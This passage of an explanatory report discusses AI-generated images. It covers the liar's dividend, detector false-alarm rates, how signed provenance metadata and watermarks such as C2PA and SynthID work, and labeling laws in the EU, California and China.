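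A second objection is that many people share what suits them, whether or not it is convincing. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting Attention to Accuracy Can Reduce Misinformation Online*, showed Americans true and false news headlines. Participants rated true headlines as accurate about 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only about 6 points more willing to share them. They were about 19 points more willing to share headlines that suited their politics than ones that didn't. Making an image more realistic would probably have little effect on someone who isn't thinking about accuracy.

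However, the same researchers found that people shared more accurate headlines after a reminder to think about accuracy. Such a reminder can only help with images if people have some way to tell which ones are real. The objection also barely applies to insurers, expense departments and railway operators, who have good reason to check because they lose money when they are wrong.

The third objection is that realism has legitimate uses, such as advertising, film effects and virtual clothes fitting. The EU regulation explicitly allows try-on applications and medical simulations that show intimate parts with the person's consent. These uses are a good reason not to make generators less realistic, but a weaker reason not to mark their output, because a hidden mark doesn't change how a picture looks. Marks can still have drawbacks, for example if they reveal who made an image. California's law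 addresses this by barring the tools that read such marks from displaying personal information unless the person concerned agrees.

### Real photographs dismissed as fake

When viewers know that any picture could be generated, someone shown in an embarrassing photograph can claim that it is fake. Researchers call the benefit of such a claim the liar's dividend. The Associated Press reported a possible example in September 2025, when President Trump said that a video of objects being thrown from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his team had already indicated that it was real. He also joked about blaming AI if something really bad happened.

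*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by dismissing scandals as misinformation. Participants learned of a scandal, and some then saw the politician's denial. The denial raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it.

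This suggests that visual evidence was still hard to deny, but the researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before most people had seen convincing generated images or video, and didn't test still photographs. Viewers' suspicion of real pictures is easier to document. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study, for instance, rejected about half of the real receipts.

Greater realism therefore makes people more likely to believe fake images and to doubt real ones, and reducing one error can increase the other. A campaign that teaches people to distrust pictures may help them reject fakes, but it also helps anyone who wants to deny that a real photograph is authentic.

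### Why most alarms can be false

Detectors can also cause real photographs to be mistaken for generated images. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of generated images and 95% of photographs, which is better than many detectors do on images from new generators. If it checks 10,000 images, of which 1%, or 100, are generated, it catches 95 of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 photographs, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged images, about 16%, are actually generated.

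In general, if a share $r$ of the images is generated, and the detector flags a share $t$ of generated images and a share $f$ of photographs, then

$$P(\text{generated} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

| Share of images that are generated | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

The detector is the same in every row. Most published detector tests resemble the last row because they use similar numbers of generated images and photographs. Overall accuracy also hides the problem. In a collection where 1% of images are generated, a program that called every image a photograph would be 99% accurate without detecting any generated images.

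For 90% of alarms to be correct in that collection, the detector could wrongly flag only about one photograph in 940. A second detector could also help. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 78% of the images flagged by both would be generated. Detectors often share weaknesses, so the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof that an image is fake. An insurer who tests only claims that already look suspicious can trust an alarm more, because a larger share of those images are likely to be generated. A social network that automatically labeled every flagged picture would wrongly label about five photographs for every generated image it caught. The people in those photographs, or their opponents, could then cite the label as evidence that the events never happened.

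### How signed metadata works

A provenance record avoids some of these problems because the maker of an image attaches information about its origin, so nobody has to infer it from traces in the picture. One kind is signed metadata. The generator or camera first computes a hash $H(x)$ of the image $x$, a short string of digits that changes completely if even one pixel changes. It then combines the hash with a statement $m$, which might give the program used and the time, and signs both with a secret key:

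$$s = \text{Sign}_{\text{secret}}\big(H(x),\, m\big)$$

Anyone can check the signature $s$ with the matching public key, and a certificate shows which company that key belongs to. If someone changes the picture or the statement, the check fails. Without the secret key, a forger can't produce a new signature that passes.

The main standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a news industry standards body, notes that no other technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata.

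A valid signature proves that the key holder vouched for a statement about this exact image, but not that the statement is true or that the scene is what it seems. If a photographer points a signing camera at a screen showing a generated picture, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. The signing system can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not recorded in the normal way.

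The other weakness is that metadata is stored separately from the pixels in the file, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading can also remove it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and the notice was in the description.

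### How watermarks work

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. A simple version starts with a secret pattern $p$ that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of an image's $n$ pixels. The generator adds the pattern to the brightness of the pixels, raising some by one level out of 255 and lowering the others by one. To look for the mark, a program measures how far each pixel's brightness $x_i$ lies from the picture's average $\bar{x}$ and calculates

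$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

$T$ is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the random error in $T$ for a 256×256 picture is about $50/\sqrt{65{,}536} \approx 0.2$. A program that flags anything above 0.6 would catch about 98% of marked pictures and wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked ones. At 1024×1024, the random error falls to about 0.05, and false alarms practically disappear.

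Watermarks can largely avoid the base-rate problem because their designers can choose a signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance. But cropping can break a simple watermark by shifting the pixels out of line with its pattern, and compression can smooth the pattern away. For SynthID, Google instead trained one neural network to add a mark and another to find it after such changes.

In January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a picture spread online that seemed to show him flanked by two US agents. WIRED ran it through Google's checker, which found a SynthID watermark. This was much stronger evidence that the picture was synthetic than a visual flaw such as an odd-looking hand would have been, but it was only available because whoever made the picture had used a Google system and hadn't removed the watermark.

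A marked image can still show a real scene. Someone could upload a real photograph to an AI editor, ask for a trivial change and get back a marked copy. A viewer with only the mark to go on might then doubt the photograph. A useful record therefore has to show whether AI created the image or altered it, and California now requires this distinction.

The EU's code generally asks for both methods. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code requires several layers of marking because no single technique is currently enough to meet the legal standard. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the final code softened an earlier requirement for watermarks that the public can read. A person checking an image may therefore still have to try several companies' tools.

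### What a missing record means

A missing mark is usually weak evidence that a picture is a photograph. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images on a website are generated, and 30 of those still have a readable mark. Of the 970 images without one, 70 are generated, so finding no mark lowers the chance that an image was generated only from 10% to 7.2%.

If 95 of the 100 generated images had a readable mark, only 5 of the 905 unmarked images, or about 0.6%, would be generated. A missing mark would then be good evidence that a typical image is real. It would be much weaker evidence for a picture that someone had a strong motive to fake, since that person could remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. A missing record is not a sign that an image is fake, because most existing photographs never had one.

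### Who has adopted provenance records

The EU's code is voluntary, but the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18, 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section on marking, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Black Forest Labs. These 103 include the companies behind most of the leading image models, but not xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba or ByteDance, which may still comply with the law in other ways. Signing is only a promise, so the list doesn't show how many images have a working mark.

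Google said in November 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content with SynthID. People who make fakes have a reason to remove such marks, so signing real photographs could eventually help more, because honest photographers have a reason to keep the signatures. Some cameras now sign the photographs they take, including the one in Google's Pixel 10 phone.

### Labeling law in the European Union

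*Article 50* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to comply.

People and organizations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake closely resembles a person, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, so the generator's hidden mark is not enough. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes an optional icon for the disclosure.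 Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

The duty to disclose doesn't apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media, because that person falls outside the AI Act. Many harmful fakes probably spread this way. The generator's provider still has to mark the image, so the hidden mark may be the only sign of its origin. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

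Some details were still unsettled when the law took effect. The European Commission approved a draft of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) in July, but the guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

### Labeling law in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act relies on hidden marks. It took effect in August 2026, and lawmakers amended it on September 30. The amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, covers any publicly accessible generator, while the earlier version covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Each image must contain a hidden record of the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the image. Providers must also offer a free tool to read these records, but they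 no longer have to give users the option of a visible label.

Californians currently see an image's provenance data only if they suspect the image and check it themselves. That should change on January 1, 2027, when the law described in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) will require large online platforms to look for provenance data, show users the information it contains about an image's origin, and avoid knowingly removing it. These requirements directly address the failure that The Washington Post found, but they cover only provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. From 2028, cameras and other recording devices will also have to add provenance data, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

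China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, require a hidden label in the file's metadata and a clearly visible label on images that could mislead the public. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for an image without the visible label, but the provider must then make the user responsible for labeling it, and must keep a log for at least six months.

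Chinese platforms also have to check what users upload. They must label an image as generated if its metadata identifies it as generated, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected of being generated if there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform finds other signs. These three labels communicate uncertainty better than a yes or no. But the third depends on detection, so it has the base-rate problem and could cast doubt on many real photographs.

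All these laws are easiest to enforce against companies that run generators as online services. Someone who downloads a model can often delete the step that adds the mark, and authorities may never find out who did it.

### From withholding models to marking their output

In 2022 and 2023, Google's researchers responded to the risk by not releasing their models. Saharia and colleagues decided not to release Imagen's code or a public demo, partly because the model could be used for harassment and misinformation. They also cited pornography and racist slurs in part of the training data, stereotypes in the output and the model's difficulty depicting people. They planned to look for a way to release such systems that would allow outside audits without unrestricted access.

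Chang and colleagues withheld Muse's code and a demo for similar reasons, though only "at this point in time". They warned especially against using such models to generate people and faces.

Withholding one model did little to limit access to the technology. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August 2022, three months after the Imagen paper appeared. Google itself began offering Imagen to business customers in 2023 and introduced its SynthID watermark that August. By late 2026, the public could use the leading image models of OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google. These companies now manage the risk mostly by refusing some prompts, filtering output and marking images, and they still keep the models on their own servers.

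Since December 2, 2026, an EU regulation has barred providers from putting an image generator on the market if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce non-consensual intimate images and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. If users get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective steps that are reasonable for the way it released the system. Those steps may be very limited for a model that people have already downloaded, because the provider can't change their copies.
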